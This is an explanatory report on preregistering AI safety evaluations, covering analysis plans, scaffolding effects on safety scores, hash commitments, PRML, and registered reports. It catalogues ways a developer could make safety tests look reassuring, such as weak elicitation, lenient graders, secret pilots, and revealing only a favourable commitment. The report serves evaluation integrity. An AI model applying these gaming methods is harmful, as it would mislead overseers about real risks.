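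FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers in the field, write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibilities. The registry doesn't show why a result is missing.

According to Wicks and Clissold, by April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the agency's official list of notices and penalties (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*) showed no fines against any of the eight recipients. Russo (2026) reported letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October (*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

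Registration remains incomplete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) covers 1,091 trials that reached their primary completion date between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results in a registry for 46%, but 81% had results in a registry, article, abstract or poster within five years.

### Why a registry entry needs a detailed plan

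Economists have tested whether registration reduces p-hacking in their own field. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) uses 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking tends to make p-values pile up just below 0.05. The study found no meaningful difference in this pile-up between registered and unregistered studies, but significantly less p-hacking in registered studies with a complete analysis plan.

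Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so some of the difference may arise because more careful researchers were likelier to write one. But a detailed plan also limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the data. A developer that registers a study of "whether our new safeguard reduces harmful answers" can still choose the prompts, the grader and the definition of harm at that point. A plan that fixes all three leaves it far fewer ways to find an improvement.

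Psychologists often depart even from detailed plans. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from *Psychological Science* articles that carried a preregistration badge. Only two followed their plans without deviation. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared a much larger set of plans and papers and found that more than half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis. It did not find sufficient evidence that hypotheses added later were more likely to be significant, so sloppiness may account for many of the departures. Whatever the cause, readers who rely on the badge without reading the plan will miss these departures.

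### The objection that registration cannot repair weak theory

Some critics think reformers have misdiagnosed the problem. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is informative only if the hypothesis follows from a good theory. Researchers with a vague theory can register almost any prediction and, if it fails, adjust the theory and register another. Registering a prediction doesn't improve the theory, and the critics worry that readers will take registration as a sign of quality.

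AI safety is vulnerable to this criticism because researchers often don't know how a test score relates to real danger. Anthropic plans to retire its DNA-screening test for this reason. A registered plan would have fixed the passing score in advance without making it more meaningful.

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) make a more technical objection in *The Case for Formal Methodology in Scientific Reform*. They show that researchers can draw valid conclusions from data they have already inspected if their calculations properly account for how they used it. On this view, preregistering an analysis is neither necessary nor sufficient for sound statistics.

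Lakens (2019) defends preregistration on narrower grounds in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*. He argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let others judge how severely a study tested its claim, meaning how likely the study was to prove the claim wrong if it was false. Preregistration can do this without improving the theory. This also answers much of the technical objection, because outsiders can check a correction for repeated analyses only if they know which analyses the researchers ran.

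The critics were writing mainly about academics, who may fool themselves but seldom have a product to sell. The case for registration is stronger when the researcher's employer has a financial stake in the result. Still, the critics are right that registration doesn't fix a study that tests the wrong thing, and a developer could use it to make such a study look rigorous.

### What made the rules enforceable

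Drug companies register trials partly because they need things that others control, the most valuable of which is permission to sell. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company's evidence is inadequate, so it has the most power before the drug goes on sale. Its record after approval is less clear. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many studies the FDA allowed companies to finish after approval are late. But RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *Study* (2026) that a July 2026 analysis found companies had completed such studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, and had published the vast majority of the results. Companies may often finish these studies, but later than they promised.

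AI developers face no equivalent of drug approval in the United States or the European Union. No regulator there reviews a full file of a developer's safety studies before a general-purpose model goes on sale, so a missing study rarely threatens a release.

Journals have little power over developers either. A drug company wants its trial published in a respected journal, but a developer can put its findings in a model report on its own website. The ICMJE rule would apply to only a few AI studies, such as a randomized trial of a chatbot as a treatment for depression, and only if the developer wanted to publish in a medical journal.

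Some developers face ethics boards, which review research on people before it starts and can refuse a study. The board receives a copy of the plan before the researchers have any data. US rules mainly require this review for government-funded research and trials of FDA-regulated products, so a developer that pays for its own uplift study may not need it. Tests that involve only a model have no human participants for a board to protect. For medical trials, ICMJE does not accept a board's approval as a substitute for public registration.

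Trials are also hard to hide, because a company has to recruit patients through hospitals and often follow them for years. Many outsiders know about a trial long before it has results, which makes it difficult to run one secretly and register it only if it succeeds. But an AI developer can test a model on its own servers in an afternoon, see the scores, and then register the test as if it had not yet begun. Human uplift studies are the closest AI equivalent to a clinical trial in this respect, because they need volunteers and can take weeks. Even so, a developer can ask the volunteers to sign confidentiality agreements.

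## Writing an analysis plan for an AI safety experiment

A plan for testing an AI model has to specify more choices than a plan for a drug trial, and changing one of them may take a single line of code. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices in seven groups, from model selection to the final write-up, and proposes a registration template to address them.

### The choices a plan should fix

Vaccaro is writing about behavioral experiments, such as testing whether a model plays an economic game the way a person would, but most of the list also applies to safety tests. The table adapts the list to show how a developer could use each choice to get a more reassuring result, and what the plan would have to state to prevent this.

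| Choice | How a developer could misuse it | What the plan should state |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Test several snapshots and report the safest | The exact snapshot |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Add a safety reminder that the public product lacks | The full text |
| Tools and scaffolding (software that has a model work in several steps) | Withhold tools that a real attacker would have | Every tool and the scaffold's design |
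| Sampling settings | Reduce randomness until rare harmful answers disappear | Temperature (the randomness setting) and maximum answer length |
| Effort spent drawing out the ability | Give up after one simple prompt | Staff hours, attempts per task and computing budget |
| Task selection | Drop the dangerous tasks that the model did well | The task list, or the rule for drawing it |
| Grader | Try several and keep the most lenient | The grader's version and instructions |
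| Exclusions | Discard awkward answers as malformed | How to treat refusals, errors and unreadable answers |
| Number of runs | Repeat the test and report the best run | Runs per task and how to combine them |
| Stopping rule | Stop as soon as the result looks good | When testing ends and who may see scores before then |
| Decision threshold | Set the danger level just above the score | The score that counts as danger or success |

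A company can change how a model behaves without renaming it, so Vaccaro asks for the exact version and the date of access. The template also requires the complete text of prompts instead of a summary, because small changes in wording or layout can shift a model's behavior.

Vaccaro warns that researchers who hope to find an effect may give a model extra "thinking room" in the conditions where they expect it to do well. A developer that hopes to find no dangerous ability is tempted to give the model too little, so its plan should set a minimum effort as well as a maximum.

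The template also asks how many prompts the researchers tried in pilot tests, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not necessarily cheating, but readers should know about the other fourteen because the registered prompt may have been chosen because it produced the expected result. Asking about pilots makes it harder for a developer to run five informal ones and register only the favorable one, though the developer could still lie about them.

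### How much these choices matter

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University measured how much some of these choices change safety scores, and registered the main hypotheses and analyses beforehand. The study tested the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The benchmarks test for social bias, answers based on common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

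The models answered the questions directly and inside three scaffolds. One had the model reason in stages and gave it simple tools such as a calculator. Another had a second copy of the model criticize the draft answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and combined the answers.

After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored answers. The models answered safely 75.9% of the time when asked directly and 68.6% of the time under map-reduce. Part of that drop probably came from the test itself, because splitting a multiple-choice question usually removed the answer options from the parts. In a smaller check on two benchmarks, Gringras put the options back, and four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss. A developer that registered only "we will test the model in a map-reduce scaffold" would not have specified whether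 the parts keep the answer options.

The other two scaffolds each lowered the overall rate by 0.8 points. With so many answers, even this small difference was statistically significant. But Gringras had also registered a margin of two points in either direction, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. An equivalence test checks whether the whole range of plausible values for an effect lies inside such a margin, and for both scaffolds it did. Researchers can use this test to show that an effect is negligible, which they cannot show just by failing to find a significant one. They have to set the margin in advance, because a developer that had seen the result could choose a margin wide enough to cover it.

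A negligible average can hide large effects. The critic lowered scores on the bias benchmark by about 7.6 points and raised them on the misconceptions benchmark by 4.1. Even the bias result combines two opposite changes. Some of the bias questions come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and the unbiased reply is to say so. The critic raised the share of correct replies to these questions from 96.8% to 98.6%. When the passage does contain the answer, the critic cut the share of correct replies from 84.9% to 67.9%. A developer could truthfully report that the critic reduced bias, lowered accuracy, or made no important difference overall. The plan has to specify which of these figures is the main outcome.

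Question format also affected the results. On 70 sycophancy questions, five models resisted the pressure to agree in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of free-form answers. GPT-5.2 did best in multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 in free form, so a developer could have changed which model ranked first by switching formats. Gringras graded the two formats by different methods, which may explain some of the gap.

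The choice of grader could reverse a finding. Gringras registered a language model to judge whether an answer was a refusal, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. The current version uses the registered judge and compares the two methods on five exploratory findings. The phrase-matching program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. By the program's count, DeepSeek V3.2 had softened by 14.2 points on borderline requests, whereas the judge found a shift of 3.6 points in the opposite direction. The program also found leaked information in 39.3% of the intermediate steps examined, compared with 4.4% for the judge.

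A second language model matched the registered judge's grades on about 95% of a sample, which is some evidence that the judge was the better grader. Gringras also had a reason to prefer the judge that did not depend on the results, because the plan had specified it.

Gringras's plan lists 29 analytic choices, in areas such as scoring, data and statistics. If each had only two options, there would be more than 500 million ways to analyze the experiment (2²⁹). Gringras's main check tried 18 combinations of three choices (which benchmarks to include, which models, and how to treat unreadable answers), and a broader check tried 384 combinations of nine choices. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all of the main check's 18 combinations. The tool-using scaffold had a significant effect in only 12, and in at least two of those it appeared to improve safety. A developer could have picked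 an analysis to support either conclusion about the tool-using scaffold, but would have struggled to find one in which map-reduce did not significantly lower safety.

Registration did not prevent mistakes in Gringras's study. The questions Gringras first registered as a sycophancy test turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added a real sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the old questions as a comparison. The published list of deviations also includes a different statistical model, a sixth AI model and an output limit that a configuration error set too low. A registered follow-up was supposed to use fresh questions, but all 600 came from the main study, so Gringras presents its results as descriptive.

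Programming errors can also go unnoticed despite a good plan. In a side experiment, a program that searched for one-letter answers mistook the word "I" for the letter I. This error accounted for 33 points of a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. Gringras found it by reading the raw answers, so a plan should specify who will read a sample before the scores become final.

The study has two limitations for developers. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding that model reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. The benchmarks also cover everyday properties such as bias, so they can't show how much the same choices would change scores on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

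### Six phases from question to report

The PREP-Eval protocol gives evaluators an order in which to make these decisions. Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases:

1. Goals and objectives: the evaluators write down why they are running the test, what would count as success and what resources they have.
2. Evaluation design: they compare the available methods, justify their choice and specify the analysis.
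3. Project plan: they circulate a draft to the team and then, at step 3.2, register everything decided so far.
4. Data collection: they set up the experiment, run pilots if they need them and collect the full data.
5. Data analysis: they look over the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Conclusions and review: they interpret the results and, at step 6.4, file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

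Carro and colleagues put pilots after registration, whereas Vaccaro wants pilots run first and described in the registration. Vaccaro's order seems better for tests as cheap as most AI experiments. If a team writes its plan before trying any prompts, the plan will need so many corrections that readers may struggle to tell which are harmless and which are self-serving.

Step 5.1 is a more serious weakness because it allows evaluators to revise the analysis plan after a first look at the data, provided they document the change. A developer could see that its main measure looks bad and switch to another. It would have to disclose the switch at step 6.4, but readers should still treat any analysis that changed at step 5.1 as exploratory.

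The protocol comes with six worked examples. Five apply it to existing studies, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 produce falsehoods and an evaluation of a customer-service agent. The sixth is a hypothetical comparison of two face-recognition systems. In it, the evaluators commit to reporting whether the new system is significantly better, significantly worse or no different for people of different races, genders and ages and in different lighting.

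The examples show that one format can fit very different evaluations. Three of them cover all six phases and list information missing from the original papers. But in the five real cases, Carro and colleagues wrote the plan after the study was finished, and they acknowledge that they may have misinterpreted some details. The examples therefore provide no evidence about whether registration changes what evaluators do, how long it takes, or whether a developer would follow its plan under commercial pressure. On the project's web page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues say they expect to refine the protocol as people apply it to more cases.

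They also advise against using it for purely exploratory work, for evaluations on very short timelines and for routine tests with settled methods. A developer could argue that most of its pre-release testing is either rushed or routine. But routine tests are the easiest to register because the developer can write one plan and reuse it for every model.

### A sample registration

Suppose a developer has built a filter to stop its model from helping with dangerous requests. Its registration for a test of the filter might look like this:

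| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The filter lowers the model's rate of harmful answers by at least 5 percentage points. |
| Model and settings | Snapshot 0412, with the public product's system prompt (full text attached), no tools, temperature 1 and a limit of 3,000 words per answer. |
| Requests | Outside experts wrote 1,500 dangerous requests. The team drew 500 at random for practice and locked away the other 1,000 for the test. |
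| Pilot history | Two testers spent 40 hours each on the practice requests with the filter on. They tried 60 jailbreaks (wordings that aim to get past a model's refusals). The test uses the most successful one, attached. |
| Sample size and stopping rule | The model answers each of the 1,000 test requests once with the filter and once without. Nobody sees a score until all 2,000 answers are in, and the team adds no runs after that. |
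| Main outcome | The percentage of requests that get a harmful answer, meaning one that gives practical help with the dangerous task. |
| Grader | A named version of another company's model, with its instructions attached. Two experts, who do not know which answers came from the filtered model, jointly regrade 200. If they disagree with the grader on more than 20, they regrade all 2,000. |
| Exclusions | None. A refusal counts as harmless. If the system fails three times to return an answer, the missing answer counts as harmful with the filter and harmless without it. |
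| Statistical test | The difference between the two percentages, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) that takes account of the pairing. |
| Threshold | The team will claim success only if the whole interval lies above 5 points. |
| What would count against the claim | An interval entirely below 5 points. The team will then report that the filter missed its target. If the interval includes 5, the result is inconclusive. |
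| Side effects | The model also answers 500 harmless requests on similar subjects, with and without the filter. If the filter raises refusals by more than 3 points, the team will report this beside the main result. |
| Exploratory analysis | Comparisons between subjects, such as biology and hacking. The team will label them exploratory. |
| Permitted deviations | The team may correct a software error if it reruns both conditions and reports the results from before and after. If it makes any other change, it will report the registered analysis too. |
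| Status | Nobody has yet put the test requests to any version of the model. |

Suppose the model gives 200 harmful answers without the filter and 140 with it. The reduction is 6 percentage points, with an interval from about 3.7 to 8.3 if 100 requests got a harmful answer only without the filter and 40 only with it. That range includes 5, so the result is inconclusive under the plan. The developer could still truthfully announce that the filter had cut harmful answers by 30%, and the fall would be statistically significant.

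If the filter had cut harmful answers to 80, the interval would run from about 9.6 to 14.4 percentage points, and the developer could claim success. This assumes that 140 requests got harmful answers only without the filter and 20 only with it. The model would still have answered 80 of the 1,000 requests harmfully. The test shows whether the filter helps against one jailbreak, so it can't establish that the model is safe to release or that the filter would stop other attacks.

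Without the entry on missing answers, a filter that often crashed the system could appear to work well. The side-effects entry has a similar purpose, because a filter that blocked every request would pass the main test.

### Exploratory research and models that change every month

Much safety research starts without a hypothesis. Testers may probe a model for days to see what goes wrong, and its successor may arrive before they have written up their findings. A detailed plan for such work would be guesswork, and writing it would take time away from testing. Vaccaro also quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who object that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it.

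Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because cost no longer discourages researchers from trying one version after another. Researchers who review existing medical studies can also reanalyze them at almost no cost, and they now widely accept registration for that reason. Some defenders of current practice would prefer that researchers publish their code so others can rerun the experiment. Published code helps outsiders check the final version but does not reveal the versions the researchers abandoned.

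Preregistration matters less for discoveries than for claims about an average or an absence, such as that a filter reduces harmful answers or that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a tester gets a model to write working malware, the malware is proof that the model can do so, whether or not anyone had planned to look for it. A developer should therefore not be able to dismiss an alarming discovery as "merely exploratory".

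Researchers can explore freely and still test what they find if they split the sample. If a team explores half of its 2,000 harmful requests and notices that the model refuses less often in Welsh, it can register that prediction and test it on the other half. Both halves may share faults, such as poor Welsh translations, so new requests from another source would be a stronger test.

Machine-learning researchers already hold back some data to test the programs they train. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) extended preregistration to studies in which researchers train a program to predict an outcome from data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites their paper as evidence that preregistration is feasible in computational research. Vaccaro notes that such a plan can specify a measure of prediction error instead of a significance test.

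Developers release new models often, so they have reason to use versioned plans. A developer could keep one standing plan for its virology tests and record the date and reason for every change. For most releases, only the name of the model snapshot would change. Carro and colleagues suggest keeping the plan in a system such as GitHub, which preserves earlier versions. They also recommend deciding in advance which tests will track a model during development and which the developer will save for the final version. The record should show which results the team had already seen when it made each change. Otherwise, a developer could replace a test because of a bad score and present the change as maintenance.

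A plan can also include changes that depend on the results. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers switch to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. They remain bound by the plan because they wrote the rule before seeing the score. When no single prompt or model is the obvious choice, researchers can register a set of them and a rule for combining the results.

Finally, a developer could register only the confirmatory step and leave its open-ended testing unregistered. This would keep the burden small, but it would let the developer call a test exploratory after seeing a bad result. One way to limit this problem would be to let a developer cite a test as evidence that a model or safeguard is safe only if it registered the test first. Testers could still search for problems without a plan, and the developer would have to register only the few tests on which it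 bases a release.

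## Proving that the plan came first

A registered plan is useful only if readers can tell that the developer wrote it before seeing the results. Clinical trials leave records with hospitals and patients, but an AI developer may hold the only logs of its tests.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration works because the data do not yet exist when researchers commit to a plan. But anyone with access to a language model can collect its answers at any time, so outsiders can't rule out that the researchers have already seen them. Vaccaro's registration template includes an attestation that data collection has not begun. This makes lying riskier for researchers' reputations, but Vaccaro concedes that it does not guarantee honesty.

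Cryptography can easily prove that a plan existed by a certain date, but proving that nobody ran the test before then is much harder.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single word gives a completely different one.

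Suppose a developer wants to fix its plan for testing a safety filter without showing the plan to rivals:

1. It writes the plan and generates a long random number, r.
2. It computes the fingerprint of the two together, c = H(plan, r), where H is the hash function.
3. It publishes c and keeps the plan and r secret.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes the plan and r with the results. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and check that it equals c.

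*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on cryptographic checks of AI models, describes the two properties that make this work. A commitment is "hiding" if c reveals nothing about the plan, and "binding" if the developer cannot feasibly open c to a different plan. Suppose the plan required the filter to cut harmful answers by 5 points, but the filter cut them by only 4. To cheat, the developer would need a second document that said "4 points" and had the same fingerprint. Even if the developer prepared both documents in advance, it would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find such a pair with the best known general method, far more than all the world's computers could make.

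The random number keeps rivals from using c to work out the plan. Without it, a rival who knew the developer's standard wording could compute the fingerprint of every likely version and compare each one with c. With 20 plausible thresholds, 10 benchmarks and 5 graders, there would be only 1,000 versions, which a laptop could check in under a second.

The fingerprint c does not contain a date, and a developer could backdate a page on its own website. To prove when c existed, the developer can send it to an independent time-stamping authority, which adds the time, signs c and the time together, and returns a receipt. The authority never sees the plan. The developer can also enter c in a public log, whose operator regularly publishes signed summaries of the whole list. If the operator later removed or altered an entry, the list would no longer match the earlier summaries.

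Some AI researchers already use parts of this system. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes its plans' fingerprints and instructions for recomputing them. The fingerprints show that nobody has changed the plans since the fingerprints were made. The plans are stored in git, a system for tracking versions of files, but git's dates alone can't prove when the researchers wrote them, because researchers can set those dates themselves. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), the researchers deposited their protocol with Software Heritage, an outside archive of computer code, before they trained any models.

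### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open file format for recording the pass mark of an AI test before the test runs. Its author, Cüneyt Öztürk, owns a company that sells services based on it, and most of the account below comes from him.

A PRML file has nine required fields. The examples come from *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, a post by Öztürk, writing as sk8ordie84.

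| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version of the format | prml/0.1 |
| Identifier of the claim | A long unique code |
| Time of creation | May 1, 2026, 12:00 UTC |
| Metric | Accuracy |
| Comparator | At least |
| Threshold | 0.85 |
| Dataset | Its name and fingerprint |
| Seed (the number that starts the random choices) | 42 |
| Producer | The organization making the claim |

The software, called falsify, puts the file into a standard form and computes its SHA-256 fingerprint. PRML's public registry can add a signed timestamp and an entry in Rekor, a public log. After the test, the user enters the score and the software returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

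In an example from the falsify documentation, a score of 0.934 passes a threshold of 0.85. Someone then edits the threshold to 0.80. The score would still pass, but the software returns TAMPERED because the edit changed the fingerprint. A developer with a legitimate reason for a change can file an amended version that includes the fingerprint of the old one, so readers can trace the history.

According to the PRML software's documentation, a receipt shows that the file existed by a certain time, but not that the test ran afterwards. Öztürk's claim on the crowdfunding site Manifund that PRML "proves the bar was locked first" is therefore slightly too strong, although Öztürk also writes there that it does not prove a result correct. The software also accepts whatever score the user types in, so a developer could run a test on Monday, lock a convenient threshold on Tuesday and receive a valid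 time-stamp and a PASS. In August 2026 Öztürk said the main remaining technical gap was linking the commitment to evidence from the run. The software has since gained commands for this, but according to the November documentation, a receipt still does not show when the test ran.

The nine fields also omit most of the choices a safety plan should settle in advance. Naming the model is optional, and no required field covers the system prompt, the grader or how much effort goes into eliciting an ability. A developer could lock a threshold and then test several snapshots of the model until one passed. It could prevent this by hashing and time-stamping its full plan, which does not require PRML.

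Hardly anyone besides Öztürk seems to use PRML. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, lists a PRML add-on for its testing software, but Öztürk does not count such listings as adoption. In May 2026, Öztürk used PRML to register a target of at least three outside contributors to the format's next version within two weeks. *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) reports that none came forward. Öztürk also found that a bug had made the registry show eight producers when it had two. In September, Öztürk was still working on the project alone and seeking money for a first outside security review, according to Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*.

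Öztürk will stop developing the project and only maintain it unless outside demand appears by February 1, 2027. Any one of three things would count: an organization requires a PRML receipt before it accepts an evaluation, a customer pays for work that uses PRML, or a testing framework builds it in as an option. The funding page originally gave a deadline of December 1, 2026, and counted only adoption by a framework. The new test is easier to pass, but Öztürk disclosed the change.

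To show that the problem exists, Öztürk read all 29 case studies that Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox published in its 2025 and 2026 rounds. The program asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. By Öztürk's count, only 3 of the 29 case studies let a reader work out what rule separated a good result from a bad one, and just one states a numeric threshold. Öztürk has an interest in finding a problem, but has published the classification of each document so that others can dispute it.

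The count shows that the published reports omit the rules, but the teams may still have set them before testing. One assurance firm told Öztürk that its assessment plans already set the rules before testing, which Öztürk calls the best objection so far. According to the OECD, the sandbox also tests applications rather than the underlying models, so the count is weak evidence about the developers of those models.

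*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined public records for 635 AI benchmarks and found no link to a preregistration for any of them. But the field for this link is part of the paper's own new format, so it may be empty only because nobody has filled it in.

### Running the test first

A time-stamp can't expose secret pilots, because a registered rerun of the most flattering one would have a genuine date and genuine logs.

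Outside reviewers can make such pilots less useful by demanding changes to the plan before they approve it. If they ask for a different jailbreak and 500 new requests, the developer no longer knows how the test will turn out. Only changes that could affect the result help, so asking for clearer wording would not be enough. The developer could still try the revised test in secret and withdraw the plan if it disliked the score. To prevent this, the reviewers could withhold the new requests until the developer commits to the final plan.

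Thomas and colleagues propose running the registered test on a model that does not exist yet. Researchers would refine their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, a language model had to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and they assumed the true figure was zero.

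The study covered 20 models and 11 ways of setting up the analysis. When a setup produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven setups that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not produce one on the first eligible model released afterwards.

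A developer has access to its next model long before the public does, so it would have to register its plan before it finished training that model. It would also be testing its own models, and the protection was weaker, though still at least 50%, when the study considered models from only one company. The study dealt with false findings of an effect, whereas a safety test can also miss a real danger. A prompt too weak to bring out a dangerous ability in one model might be too weak for the next, so waiting for the next model might not expose a poor test.

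Run logs are another kind of evidence. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the logs record which version of the test materials each run used. Inventing a run would be hard because it would mean fabricating hours of output and millions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process), but a developer could still run an experiment in secret first and then run it again. The researchers also disclose that they drafted one of their plans while its experiment was running, though before they had read any answers.

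Researchers who register a plan before they begin can still look at results too early, and a time-stamp would not reveal it. The plan for *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* was to evaluate the models only after all sixty had finished training, but the software evaluated each one as it finished. The researchers therefore saw results before they corrected an error in a denominator and reached their verdict. They report that they did not change the scientific plan in response to the results, but acknowledge that they lost the protection that waiting was meant to provide.

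### Committing to many plans and revealing one

A commitment hides the plan, so a developer can commit to several contradictory plans. Suppose it commits to nine that differ only in the score that counts as dangerous, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. If the model scores 43%, the developer can reveal only the plan with the 50% threshold and announce that the model is below the danger level. Everyone can verify that the plan is months old. In the documentation for the JavaScript version of falsify, Öztürk acknowledges that PRML does not prevent this kind of selection.

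If a developer committed to nine plans and revealed only one, a public count of commitments would let outsiders ask about the other eight. The developer could promise to open every commitment by a fixed date, and readers could assume the worst about any that stayed closed. But a fingerprint does not show who made it, so the developer could hide extra commitments under other names. Readers should therefore accept only plans from a numbered series that the developer announced in advance. A plan from outside the series would not count as registered, and readers would notice a missing number.

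The count also helps readers interpret the results. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems that do research, counts every audit that starts, finished or not, against a preset error budget. For example, a developer testing a safeguard could allow a 5% risk of a false success and divide it equally among five planned tests. Each test would then have to reach significance at 1% instead of 5%.

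Tests for danger need a limit on misses instead. If the developer runs five independent tests on a dangerous model, each with 80% power, there is a 67% chance that at least one will give a reassuring null result. Cutting that chance to 20% would mean raising the power of each test to about 96%, which usually takes much larger samples. The developer could avoid needing larger samples by reporting all five tests together.

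### Leaving studies out of the registry

A hash cannot reveal a study that a developer never registered. To find one, an outsider would need access to the developer's internal records, such as server job logs. The outsider could then ask the developer to match randomly chosen jobs to registry entries or explain why they needed none. If ten of 1,000 jobs were unregistered safety tests, an outsider who checked 100 would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Embedded evaluators, who have access comparable to staff's, could do this work.

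The developer could delete records of incriminating jobs before the check. Publishing a fingerprint of each day's log would make this harder, because a log with later deletions would no longer match its fingerprint. The developer would still have to record the jobs honestly. Large automated evaluations would be easier to find than small tests, which are difficult to recognize because a few hundred questions to a model may look like ordinary use. For human uplift studies, the outsider could check payments to volunteers as well as computing records.

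### Public, embargoed and private registration

A developer can publish its plan immediately, publish a fingerprint and reveal the plan later, or give the plan only to a trusted third party.

| | Public | Embargoed | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders see before the test | The full plan | A fingerprint and a date | Nothing, unless the third party publishes a count |
| Who can compare the plan with the results | Anyone | Anyone, once the developer opens the plan | The third party |
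| Main weakness | Rivals and participants can read the plan | The developer may never open it | Outsiders have to trust the third party |

Public registration can also interfere with the study. A volunteer in an uplift study could look up what the researchers expect to find, and published test questions could end up in the next model's training data. The developer can avoid the second problem by publishing the plan with a cryptographic hash of the questions instead of the questions themselves.

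Embargoed registration protects the whole plan, but nobody can recover a plan from its fingerprint. A developer with a bad result could refuse to reveal the plan, or say that it had lost the random number. Developers could guard against this by depositing the plan and the number with a third party, with instructions to publish both on a fixed date.

Private registration is the easiest option for developers to accept. Carro and colleagues allow it, and the STREAM reporting standard gives credit for it. A third party could make it more useful by publishing how many plans each developer had filed and how many had results, even if the plans stayed secret. But an embargo with a fixed opening date seems better for most safety tests, because outsiders can eventually check the plan themselves.

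### Dangerous information in the registry

*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online post, warns that a registry could draw attention to dangerous research. Leaving such research out might not help, because a novice could notice the gap and work out what was missing. A researcher who registered a study and then published nothing might also reveal that the result was dangerous. The post concedes that the argument about gaps may be too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field. It still concludes that a registry's drawbacks would probably outweigh its benefits.

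The risk depends on how much an entry reveals. Developers already announce that they test models for help with biological weapons and hacking, so an attacker would learn almost nothing new from an entry titled "biology evaluation, autumn release". A plan containing a working jailbreak or a new method of attack would be much more dangerous.

A fingerprint hides these details, and the developer can commit to each part of the plan with a separate fingerprint and random number. The developer could later reveal the main outcome, the threshold and the sample size while keeping the jailbreak secret. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had changed its standard of success, and an expert with permission to see the secret parts could check the rest.

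Silence after registration would be less revealing if developers opened all their plans on a common schedule and always published at least a brief conclusion. If a developer opened nine of ten biology plans and refused to discuss the tenth, readers would suspect a dangerous finding. Even the title of a study could reveal too much about a threat that nobody has described publicly, so it would be safer to register such a study privately with a body authorized to handle that information.

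## Review before results: what machine learning tried

Unlike a time-stamped plan alone, a registered report requires a journal or conference to decide before the experiment begins whether it will publish the results. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* began accepting registered reports in 2013, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. Machine-learning researchers tried the idea at three workshops between 2019 and 2021.

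### How the two stages work

At stage one, researchers submit the introduction and methods of their paper before they have results. Reviewers can ask for a larger sample or a fairer comparison while the study can still be changed. If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal gives an in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the results, as long as the researchers carry out the plan. The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper. At stage two, reviewers check that the study followed the plan and that the data support the conclusions, but they cannot reject the paper for having a null result.

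After an in-principle acceptance, a null result is as publishable as a positive one, so the author has much less reason to bury it or to p-hack. Because reviewers have no results to judge, they have to ask whether the experiment would be informative whichever way it came out.

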